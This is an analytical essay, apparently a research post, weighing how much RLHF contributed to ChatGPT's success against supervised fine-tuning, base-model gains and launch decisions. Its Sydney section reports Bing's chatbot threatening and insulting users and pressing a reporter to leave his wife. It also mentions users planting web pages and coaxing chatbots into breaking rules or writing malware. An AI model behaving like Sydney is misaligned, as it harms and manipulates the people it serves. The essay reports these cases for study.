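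Beth Barnes raised another objection to Ngo's argument, which he records in a footnote. She argued that InstructGPT was probably overfitted to the people judging it, because it had been trained on labelers' preferences. The InstructGPT team had checked for this and found that labelers who had provided no training data preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. But the new labelers came from the same two companies and were also paid raters, rather than customers with a task to finish. The check makes it unlikely that InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of 40 particular people, but it may have learned those of paid raters in general.

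A bigger problem with the SFT comparison is that the two models learned from very different data. Labelers invented 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in the SFT training set, and the answers they wrote to prompts of this kind averaged only 38 tokens (words or pieces of words). Customers supplied about 80% of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning and testing. RLHF's advantage therefore includes the benefit of more labeling and more realistic prompts. As with the summaries, nobody spent the same effort on demonstrations. Neither experiment tested Christiano's claim that a model trained on good dialogues would have done about as well, although both show that ordinary imitation data was not enough to match RLHF.

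The labelers' instructions are some evidence for Ngo's view that a far-sighted capabilities team would have done much the same work. During training, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final tests, saying that these were what it really cared about: truthfulness and harmlessness. The resulting model was obedient enough to give shoplifting tips when asked, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive.

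InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, and most of that improvement came from RLHF. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its standard format, the largest plain GPT-3 model gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, compared with 27% for the SFT model and 69% for InstructGPT at the same size. When the prompt also told the models to say "I have no comment" unless they were certain, InstructGPT's advantage over SFT was much smaller, at 32% against 21%. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

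### What it cost in ability and computing

OpenAI found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several standard tests. It called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance that a developer must accept to get a better-aligned model. The table gives scores for the largest models, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with original text mixed in |
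|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The last column shows the finished InstructGPT. To recover the lost performance, the team also trained the model during PPO to predict passages from GPT-3's original training data. Increasing the drift penalty worked much less well. In tests on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual size failed to restore the scores.

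The team had a safety reason for reducing the alignment tax. If alignment made models worse at things people cared about, developers might prefer unaligned ones. But reducing this loss of performance also made RLHF more useful commercially, and so more attractive to companies with no interest in safety.

The fine-tuning also took little computing compared with the original training. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. SFT on the largest model took 4.9, or about 0.13% of that, and RLHF took 60, or about 1.6%. The earlier summarization work had seemed more demanding, using about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for a 6.7-billion-parameter model.

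The InstructGPT team concluded that, for its customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. The team meant this as an argument for alignment research, but anyone could also use it to get more commercial value from each dollar of computing.

### Adding ability or drawing it out

OpenAI suggested that RLHF mostly unlocks what GPT-3 could already do. The small amount of computing involved supports this, and so do tests with solved examples in the prompt. The examples show the model what the task is, so InstructGPT's skill at following instructions should matter little. At the largest size, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on four of the eight such tests and worse on the other four. If RLHF had added much general ability, InstructGPT should have improved more than that.

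InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although more than 96% of its further training data was in English and very little of it involved code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. When asked to explain one piece of code, it gave the right answer about half the time. The further training probably taught InstructGPT to carry out requests, and it applied this habit to subjects it already knew. It can hardly have learned French or programming from so few examples.

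Stiennon and colleagues also used a reward model without reinforcement learning. They had a supervised model write up to 512 summaries of a post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This gave better summaries than choosing by ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary. The language model didn't change, so it could already write every summary chosen this way.

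More recent research on reinforcement learning suggests the same. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) summarizes work from 2025 as finding that reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses its existing reasoning abilities and does not create new ones. That work was about reasoning, though, and InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

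The claim that RLHF only redistributes probability is in one sense true by definition, so it doesn't show that RLHF creates no new abilities. The formula for the ideal model multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by a factor, so an answer with zero probability would stay at zero. But a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including the proof of a theorem it has no realistic chance of finding. If training makes that proof a billion times more likely, it has redistributed probability, but it has also, for practical purposes, created an ability. A more useful test is whether someone could have got the same result from the base model with a good prompt and a reasonable number of attempts. For much of what InstructGPT did, it seems they could have. That doesn't settle what reinforcement learning can do when developers use far more than 1.6% of the original training's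 computing on it.

The idea that RLHF draws out abilities a model already has supports Christiano's view that RLHF did little for the abilities most relevant to danger, at least in 2022, but not the further claim that it had little commercial effect. Most customers will not spend an hour finding the right prompt or read through 512 answers, so an ability that takes that much effort to reach is worth little to them.

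### Later variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. It starts from the formula for the ideal model under the drift penalty. Rearranged, this formula gives an answer's reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so that term cancels, and developers can train the language model directly on people's choices using its own probabilities. In the earlier example, where β is 0.05, the model would reach the 73% prediction when the first answer's log ratio exceeded the second's by 20, since 0.05 × 20 = 1. Strictly speaking, DPO is not RLHF, because it uses no reinforcement learning, but it uses the same kind of comparisons and is designed to produce the same ideal model. It suggests that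 the comparisons were more essential than the complicated algorithm OpenAI first used to learn from them. However, DPO came too late to be an alternative for ChatGPT, and its derivation begins with the RLHF objective.

Another variant replaces some of the human judgments with a model's. Anthropic published the best-known early version, constitutional AI, in December 2022. A model criticized and revised its own answers according to a short list of written principles, and Anthropic trained it to imitate the revisions. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices helped train a reward model for the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness and used the AI-generated ones for harmlessness. The method saves a lot of labor and lets developers change a model's behavior by editing the principles instead of hiring people to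 relabel everything. It is also a modest step toward the AI-assisted supervision that Christiano and Irving had planned. The reward model still learns only what the judge prefers, so the judge's consistent mistakes become part of the training target.

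## How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

ChatGPT differed from the GPT-3 of 2020 in at least five ways, and RLHF was only one of them.

| Ingredient | GPT-3 in 2020 | ChatGPT | Did OpenAI already offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | Yes, for most of 2022 |
| SFT | None | On dialogues and instructions | On instructions only |
| RLHF | None | Several rounds, on dialogue | On GPT-3 in InstructGPT, on GPT-3.5 for a few days |
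| Interface | A text box for developers | A chat window | No |
| Access | Waiting list | Free to the public | No |

According to OpenAI's (2022) launch post for ChatGPT, trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue, and fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model on the result. For the RLHF stage, trainers talked to the chatbot and ranked alternative versions of its replies. OpenAI trained reward models on the rankings, fine-tuned the chatbot against them with PPO, and repeated the process several times. It also used a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe content, so RLHF was not solely responsible for ChatGPT's good behavior.

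### What the developers thought had changed

For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on ChatGPT, and none of them described a leap in ability. Leike pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman said that ChatGPT did about as well as its predecessors on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, said the conversational data had a big positive effect. OpenAI used conversations for both SFT and RLHF, so his comment doesn't show how much of that effect came from RLHF.

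Habryka's claim that RLHF was about the only difference from GPT-3 is false if taken literally, because the base model had improved too. OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5 in early 2022 on a mixture of text and code, as AIwire (2022) reported. But GPT-3.5 had been on sale for months without much public excitement, so the better base model can't have been enough on its own to explain ChatGPT's success.

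The launch post compares ChatGPT with InstructGPT on a trick question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that Columbus had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then played along with the premise. The improvement is striking, but OpenAI described both models as trained with RLHF, so the example doesn't show what RLHF added.

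Schulman gave another explanation in an interview with Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley. He thought ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality, perhaps also because it made things up slightly less often, and because people showed each other what it could do. Before the launch, 30 or 40 friends and family members of the staff had tried the chatbot, and they basically liked it, but nobody raved. These testers had the chat window, free access and a model trained with RLHF, so these features together did not guarantee great excitement. Sharing among a very large number of users probably contributed a lot to ChatGPT's success, and sharing on that scale required a free public release.

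Marketing contributed little to ChatGPT's success. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a release with a blog post and a single tweet from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had decided to shelve the chatbot in the fall of 2022 and reversed course in November, after more specialized products failed to catch on internally. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that he and his colleagues had not been "that enamored by" the chatbot.

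ChatGPT's developers can reliably describe how they built it, but they are poor witnesses to why the public liked it. They had already trained GPT-4 before the launch, so the chatbot looked unimpressive to them. Leike told Heaven that the team didn't understand what was driving its popularity. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models sold to developers were fundamentally the same technology, with RLHF as maybe a small difference. A small technical difference can still matter a lot to users, so her remark is compatible with either side's view.

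### Habryka's explanation and Christiano's

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, partly because it improved the chatbot's quality. He also thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF made such statements much easier to prevent. Companies did worry about what their models said. The month ChatGPT came out, Meta withdrew the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism.

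Some of what the developers told Heaven supports Habryka. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had "automatically learned refusal behavior" from its training on human preferences. Raters also liked replies that began by admitting to being a language model trained by OpenAI, and ChatGPT picked up the habit although nobody had explicitly put it in. With RLHF, a company can get behavior it wants by recognizing it when it appears, without writing an example for every occasion. The method can also produce unwanted behavior, and OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly on trainers who preferred longer answers.

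In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the discussion below it, Christiano gave three reasons for ChatGPT's success that he considered much more important than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the end user, it was easy to access, and people hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He expected the public to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

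Christiano replied that supervised data gives finer control, because the developer writes out exactly what the model should do. He guessed that OpenAI had used such data for ChatGPT, and the launch post confirms that it had. But he conceded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) "is worse," although he thought that good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He seems to have thought that SFT would have produced a somewhat worse chatbot but amazed the public about as much.

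OpenAI had a more specific reason for thinking that demonstrations are not enough. A demonstration reflects what its writer knows, even though the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. If a trainer looks up a minor poet's birthday and the model has never come across the date, imitating the trainer's answer teaches the model to state birthdays confidently whether it knows them or not. RLHF can reward the model for admitting ignorance, at least when the rater can tell that the alternative is wrong. InstructGPT's results don't show whether this helped ChatGPT cross the threshold of reliability that Schulman had in mind. RLHF accounted for most of the improvement on TruthfulQA, but on customers' tasks the model with SFT alone made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT. OpenAI also warned that reinforcement learning had no source of truth and that training a model to be more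 cautious made it decline questions it could have answered.

### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

The most direct comparison is between two GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised methods and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons suggesting that the improvement was "real but modest." If so, RLHF is unlikely to explain most of the difference in popularity between ChatGPT and earlier models that only developers used.

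Users disagreed about how much better ChatGPT was than earlier models. One commenter under Christiano's post had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and was unimpressed, but found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, though more annoying and with a worse interface. These impressions are compatible, because text-davinci-003 came out only a few days before ChatGPT. People used to text-davinci-002 first saw the better base model with reinforcement learning on top of it at the end of November 2022.

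The same dates weaken the popular argument that RLHF mattered little because the technology had been available to developers for a year and nobody had cared. For most of 2022, developers had either GPT-3.5 with supervised training or a GPT-3 model that OpenAI described as trained with RLHF. They did not have GPT-3.5 with RLHF until text-davinci-003, which ChatGPT overshadowed before the public had time to respond to it.

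OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and on model outputs that human reviewers had given the highest ratings, a method it called FeedME. This is RLHF in the loose sense. Some of the outputs may have come from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A small gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would then show that a simpler way of using human ratings works nearly as well as PPO, but not that a company could have done without human ratings. OpenAI also warned that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so text-davinci-003 may have had other advantages.

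In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Junjie Ye and colleagues (2023) tested both models and four others from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series on 21 language-understanding datasets. They concluded that RLHF made responses more human-like but made the models worse at some of the tasks. This agrees with Schulman's remark about benchmarks. Standard tests of ability were a poor way to measure how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success.

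### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft gave some users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, threatened and insulted people, and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that Sydney was not trained with RLHF and that its unhinged outputs suggest RLHF was important for making ChatGPT user-friendly.

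The claim about Sydney's training began as a guess by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. According to Willison's *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, Branwen thought that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI before the RLHF stage and hurried to release it before Google had a competing product. He thought that OpenAI would have had little reason to hand over years of user feedback and expensive human ratings, and that Microsoft had too little time to build its own RLHF system. Sydney tended to repeat itself, as base models do, and it became wilder as a strange conversation went on, whereas ChatGPT usually recovered. When a Microsoft manager described the company's safety work on Bing, she mentioned fine-tuning, classifiers and simulated hostile users, but not RLHF.

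Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, which fits Branwen's guess about the base model and Schulman's recollection that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. Microsoft's confirmation doesn't establish that the model had received no RLHF. OpenAI had told Heaven only that Microsoft had customized one of its next-generation models, which incorporated "advancements from ChatGPT and GPT-3.5", and those advancements may or may not have included RLHF.

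Others explained Sydney's behavior differently. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested among other things that Microsoft had turned off a filter to learn what could go wrong, or had expected careful prompting to be enough. Gary Marcus, in a post that Communications of the ACM republished, added that Microsoft might have tried to reuse OpenAI's existing RLHF on a newer model and found that it didn't work. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post that collected examples of the behavior, suggested that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models. Branwen's guess seems to me the most likely.

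Habryka accepted it and concluded that if Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and ended up with something "economically unviable," then RLHF made the difference between a product and no product. He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF, because more supervised training wouldn't be enough.

Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Sydney was repetitive, while text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of LaMDA, Google's chatbot, did not have this problem, even though neither had been through RLHF. Better supervised data could apparently have prevented at least that defect. Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he was skeptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to solve the problem with supervised training alone, the failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

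Unlike ChatGPT at the time, Sydney also had live access to the web. It could read news stories about its own strange behavior, and users tried to plant pages for it to find. "Economically unviable" was also too strong, since Microsoft kept the chatbot running and stopped many of the worst exchanges by limiting the length of conversations. The limit made the product less useful for long conversations, but it was the sort of hacky fix that Christiano had said could do a lot of what RLHF does.

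### Average answers and worst answers

Branwen made a more general point in the same discussion that doesn't depend on how Microsoft trained Sydney. Comparisons like the one between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 mostly measure average quality on ordinary tasks. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about the worst things it will say to people trying to embarrass the company. Two models with nearly equal average quality can differ greatly in how badly they behave in those conversations.

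Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a hostile prompt gets an outrageous answer from one model once in 1,000 attempts and from another once in 10,000. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A determined user who tries 1,000 times therefore has a 63% chance of getting an outrageous answer from the first model and about a 10% chance from the second. The two models would probably look the same on a test of a few hundred ordinary questions.

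After 100,000 attempts, though, somebody will almost certainly have succeeded with both. Millions of people used ChatGPT, and they soon got it to write malware and offensive songs, so RLHF can't have spared OpenAI all embarrassment. At most it made the failures rarer and harder to produce, so that they looked like the work of mischievous users. Agarwal made this excuse to Heaven, saying that people had to use convoluted methods to get something bad out of the model. Sydney's users often got bad responses with much less effort.

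The worst answers mattered more to some companies than to others. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Gizmodo reported that Google executives had told employees that releasing AI models too quickly could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI was less demanding. Schulman said ChatGPT only had to be more factually accurate and safer than the language models already available, and that limited tests had shown it to be a bit better. Agarwal said GPT-3.5 could also produce all of ChatGPT's unwanted outputs. So OpenAI might have released a chatbot with supervised training only, as Microsoft apparently did a few months later. Branwen's argument better explains why a chatbot could stay in public use, and why cautious companies could follow, than why OpenAI launched one.

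Many users also care little about the worst answers. One commenter generated five answers to each prompt and used the best, so a bad one hardly mattered. For someone like that, the right measure is the average or even the best answer.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis as saying of Sparrow that the raw networks "were not that compelling to talk to" and that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its success. But he was comparing it with raw networks, which Christiano never suggested releasing. DeepMind's figures have the same limitation. When people tried to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules, they succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original dialogue model, which was a base model with a prompt telling it how to behave. This suggests that Sparrow's training helped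 a lot against hostile users, but it is not evidence that good supervised training would have helped less.

### How far imitation can go

In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, came closer to testing Christiano's claim. They made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no reward model or reinforcement learning. People rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

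LIMA is the best single piece of evidence for Christiano, because a model trained on a small set of good demonstrations did about as well as the model that is supposed to show the benefits of RLHF. It also supports Fedus's remark about conversational data, since adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%. However, LIMA was built on LLaMA rather than GPT-3.5, and some of its success may have come from the different base model.

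LIMA did worse on the kind of test Branwen had in mind. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues had trained it on very few safety examples, so more might have helped. They acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues did without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts instructions and three example exchanges before the user's question and gives the whole text to a base model. With GPT-4 as the main judge, some base models prompted this way did as well as versions trained with SFT or RLHF. The researchers also compared base and fine-tuned models word by word, and found that the fine-tuned model's word was the base model's most likely word at more than three-quarters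 of positions. The differences were largely in style, such as opening phrases and safety disclaimers. In 2024, Hao Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL still scored lower than fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, a standard test that includes follow-up questions.

Unlike OpenAI in 2022, both teams had already seen ChatGPT, so they knew what a good assistant's answer looked like and could write or select examples accordingly. OpenAI had to find this out, and ranking a model's attempts is a good way to discover preferences that nobody has yet put into words. Imitation may therefore be nearly as good as RLHF for reproducing a successful chatbot, but may have been less useful for developing the first one.

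There is also some doubt about what the people judging these models were measuring. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained weaker models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had copied its confident style but not its factual accuracy. This is evidence against imitation as a way to build a good assistant, but much weaker evidence against it as a way to attract public attention, because most people who tried ChatGPT in its first week weren't running targeted tests.

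More recent comparisons use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried two ways of improving a model with 32 billion parameters. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems in a competition for strong high school mathematicians. After SFT on about 800,000 examples instead, it solved 73%. But DeepSeek had produced those examples with the help of R1, a much larger model that it had trained by reinforcement learning, so SFT was an efficient way to pass on abilities that DeepSeek had first obtained with reinforcement learning.

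Tianzhe Chu and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In one experiment, a model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and then had to use instructions such as "left" and "right" instead. Its accuracy at each step under the new rules rose from 81% to 92% with reinforcement learning but fell to about 1% with further SFT. If the same is true of conversation, a chatbot trained only on demonstrations would cope worse with users who do something unexpected, as Habryka and Branwen suspected. The result may not carry over, though, because most conversation doesn't have right answers the way navigation does.

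In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Gokul Swamy and colleagues asked why it helps to train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning, when methods such as DPO learn from the same human preference comparisons in a single step. The extra step can't add information about what people want. They argue that recognizing a good answer is often simpler than producing one, so a model can learn to judge from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write. In their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, training on the model's own new attempts beat training on a fixed set of comparisons. The advantage disappeared when the summaries were only two words long, and writing one was about as easy as judging it. This is a reason to expect RLHF to do better than SFT on long, open-ended answers, but it doesn't show how much RLHF improved ChatGPT.

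### Which comparison favors whom

Christiano has the stronger argument about average quality. The modest gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 and the success of LIMA suggest that a chatbot trained on good demonstrations could have impressed the public in 2022. On control, Habryka's argument is stronger. Sydney, LIMA's weakness with malicious prompts and the developers' account of how ChatGPT learned to refuse requests support his view, although each has another possible explanation.

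None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF, because something else always changed with it. text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, Sydney had a different base model and could search the web, Hassabis was thinking of raw networks, and LIMA was made when ChatGPT already existed as an example to aim for. A fair test would have needed two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, one trained with RLHF and the other on demonstrations that took as much human effort, both released free to the same public. Even then, one might have become more popular by luck, because it went viral first.

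The evidence best fits a middle position. A chatbot probably didn't need RLHF to astonish people who had never used a language model, so Habryka's estimate of at least half looks too high for the initial excitement. It looks more reasonable for the period that followed, when companies with reputations to lose had to decide whether they could release a chatbot to the public.

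## Whether others would have built the same thing anyway

People who say that all this would have happened anyway may have any of three alternative histories in mind.

- Safety researchers leave RLHF alone, and somebody else perhaps develops it later.
- Nobody develops RLHF, and companies have to make do with SFT and similar methods.
- OpenAI has RLHF but does not launch a free chatbot in November 2022.

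The evidence needed depends on which counterfactual is being considered. Without the safety researchers, the outcome would have depended on who else was working on RLHF or soon would have been. Without RLHF at all, it would have depended on how good the substitutes were. Without the ChatGPT launch, it would have depended on which other companies had a chatbot and were willing to release it.

Christiano's defense of RLHF makes three claims: others would have developed it later, imitation learning works nearly as well, and GPT-4 would have alerted the public to AI anyway. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, if a rival had launched a chatbot in 2023 using methods from OpenAI's papers, ChatGPT's launch would have been replaceable, but the research behind it might not have been.

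### Instruction tuning without RLHF

Even without RLHF, companies would have had a way to make base models follow instructions. In September 2021, four months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) described a method that used only supervised training. The Google team took 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and answering questions, wrote about ten templates for each that phrased the task as an instruction, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the mixture.

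The team left whole types of task out of training, then tested the model on them to see whether it had learned to follow instructions in general. The model, called FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given any solved examples. The fine-tuning used about 250 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the base model's original dataset.

A month later BigScience, an open research collaboration organized by the company Hugging Face, published a similar model called T0. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reports that T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from task types it had not trained on, although it was about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size. Thirty-six volunteers from 24 institutions wrote T0's prompts. BigScience let anyone download the models, while Google published the code for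 FLAN's training data but did not release FLAN itself.

Neither team presented its work as safety research. Wei and colleagues wanted language models to reach a broader audience, and Sanh and colleagues wanted a model that was less sensitive to how users worded their requests. The same problems had bothered OpenAI's customers. One forum commenter later called instruction tuning without reinforcement learning a very obvious step toward commercial use, and noted that several groups had taken it at about the same time. The commenter also doubted that RLHF research had done much for alignment after the first few papers, so they were hardly making excuses for the field.

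FLAN and T0 were poor substitutes for InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on each project's data, and its labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models almost 80% of the time. The public datasets mostly contained tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and answering questions. These tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

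By 2021, people with no stake in alignment had found the method but were training on the wrong data. OpenAI could see what its customers typed, but Google lacked this kind of data because it did not yet sell a language model to developers. That would have delayed Google, but collecting better requests and answers doesn't require RLHF.

### Who else was learning from human ratings

Christiano thought someone else would very likely have done RLHF if he hadn't. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that it would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had research taste similar to Christiano's. Christiano also thought Schulman had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, and would have done so even without RLHF. Christiano had talked to many people at OpenAI before starting on RLHF, and thought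 it was never remotely plausible that nobody would try reinforcement learning on language models.

Habryka was unimpressed by the example because he thought Schulman would have listened to a safety argument against the work. A separate discussion of Schulman's WebGPT project lends this some support. Someone who had discussed that project's risks with people at OpenAI guessed that it probably would not have gone ahead if the case against it had been strong, but admitted to having only indirect knowledge of how OpenAI made decisions.

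Habryka said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams at organizations without such close ties to Christiano. When ChatGPT launched, he said, no other lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he did not count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also thought the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT showed that the outcome was not inevitable. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

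He overlooked DeepMind, which had trained Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022. But Sparrow does little to support Christiano's argument, because Irving had brought the approach from OpenAI. DeepMind also had a group using human feedback to train characters in a virtual world to follow spoken or written instructions. According to *What just happened?*, Ngo, Leike and a colleague had done early work of this kind in 2019 as members of DeepMind's safety team, so that group's work was not clearly independent of alignment research either.

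Better examples come from universities. In 2018 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, most of them at Heidelberg, collected human ratings of translations, trained a model to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward for training a translation system. In September 2019, the same month that OpenAI published its first RLHF results on language, Florian Böhm and colleagues, mostly in Darmstadt, did much the same with ratings of summaries. The 2017 paper by Christiano and his colleagues was already public, so this work may not have been entirely independent of it. But both groups were trying to fix their field's automatic scores for text, which often disagree with human readers, rather than pursuing an alignment plan. Their models were small and nothing like InstructGPT, but the central idea of RLHF for text did not depend on a few people at OpenAI.

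Habryka says no other company had picked up RLHF by 2022 because companies hadn't seen its value. Christiano says there was little to see until models became good enough. Companies may also have expected to need RLHF later but had no reason to invent it themselves, because OpenAI published its methods in 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022. That possibility makes it harder to tell whether they would have developed it without OpenAI.

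Habryka recalled, with the caveat that he might be misremembering, that Christiano used to argue that if the lack of RLHF were really an obstacle to commercial use, more people who cared about capabilities would already have been working on it. ChatGPT is a good reason to distrust arguments that assume companies quickly find valuable opportunities. Whatever made it popular, larger companies had missed an enormous opportunity, so the industry might also have been slow to develop RLHF.

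Companies moved quickly after seeing ChatGPT. In July 2023, less than eight months after the launch, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, which it had trained with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons. Meta had both a published method and proof of demand, so it would probably have taken longer without the safety researchers' work. My best guess is a delay of a year or two, because the idea was already circulating in universities and the remaining work required money more than new ideas. No evidence establishes the exact figure.

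### Chatbots from other groups

Several chatbots existed before ChatGPT. The table shows how their developers had trained them and who could use them.

| Chatbot | Developer | Training after the base model | Public access before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | SFT, with human ratings used to filter and rank replies | Restricted demos for registered users from August 2022 |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | SFT on dialogues and human feedback | Free to US adults from August 2022 |
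| Character.AI | Character.AI | Largely unpublished | Free to the public from September 2022 |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | SFT and RLHF | None |
| Claude | Anthropic | Included RLHF | None |

Google announced LaMDA, which was built on the same base model as FLAN, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated its replies for safety and for qualities such as being sensible and interesting, and Google trained the model to predict their ratings. LaMDA wrote several possible replies, discarded the ones with low predicted safety and chose the one with the best predicted quality from the rest. This is close to using a reward model without reinforcement learning, and the team that developed it mainly wanted to improve conversation.

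Google was unwilling to release its chatbot, LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pushed for a public release and that executives had refused, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. When Google opened LaMDA to some outsiders in August 2022, it limited them to a few narrow demos, including one in which the chatbot tried to keep every conversation about dogs.

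Meta was bolder and released BlenderBot 3 in a chat window, free to any adult in the United States. The model had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and could search the internet. Within days it was repeating conspiracy theories to reporters, and most of the public soon forgot it. It is the best available evidence that a large model, a chat window and free access were not enough to produce ChatGPT's success. RLHF may have made the difference, but Meta's base model was also much weaker than GPT-3.5, so BlenderBot's failure does not show how GPT-3.5 would have done with BlenderBot's kind of training.

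Character.AI found enthusiastic users. It let people talk to fictional characters and imitations of celebrities, and warned them that everything the characters said was made up. That made errors much less embarrassing, but also meant few people would have seen it as a rival to Google's search engine.

If OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT, the public would still have had chatbots, but the industry might have gone on treating them as toys or liabilities for a while. The delay would probably have lasted only months, because OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 in early 2023, unless it had decided to hold that back as well. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so a short delay would show that the November launch mattered less than people think without helping us judge whether RLHF mattered.

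### Claude and the other safety researchers

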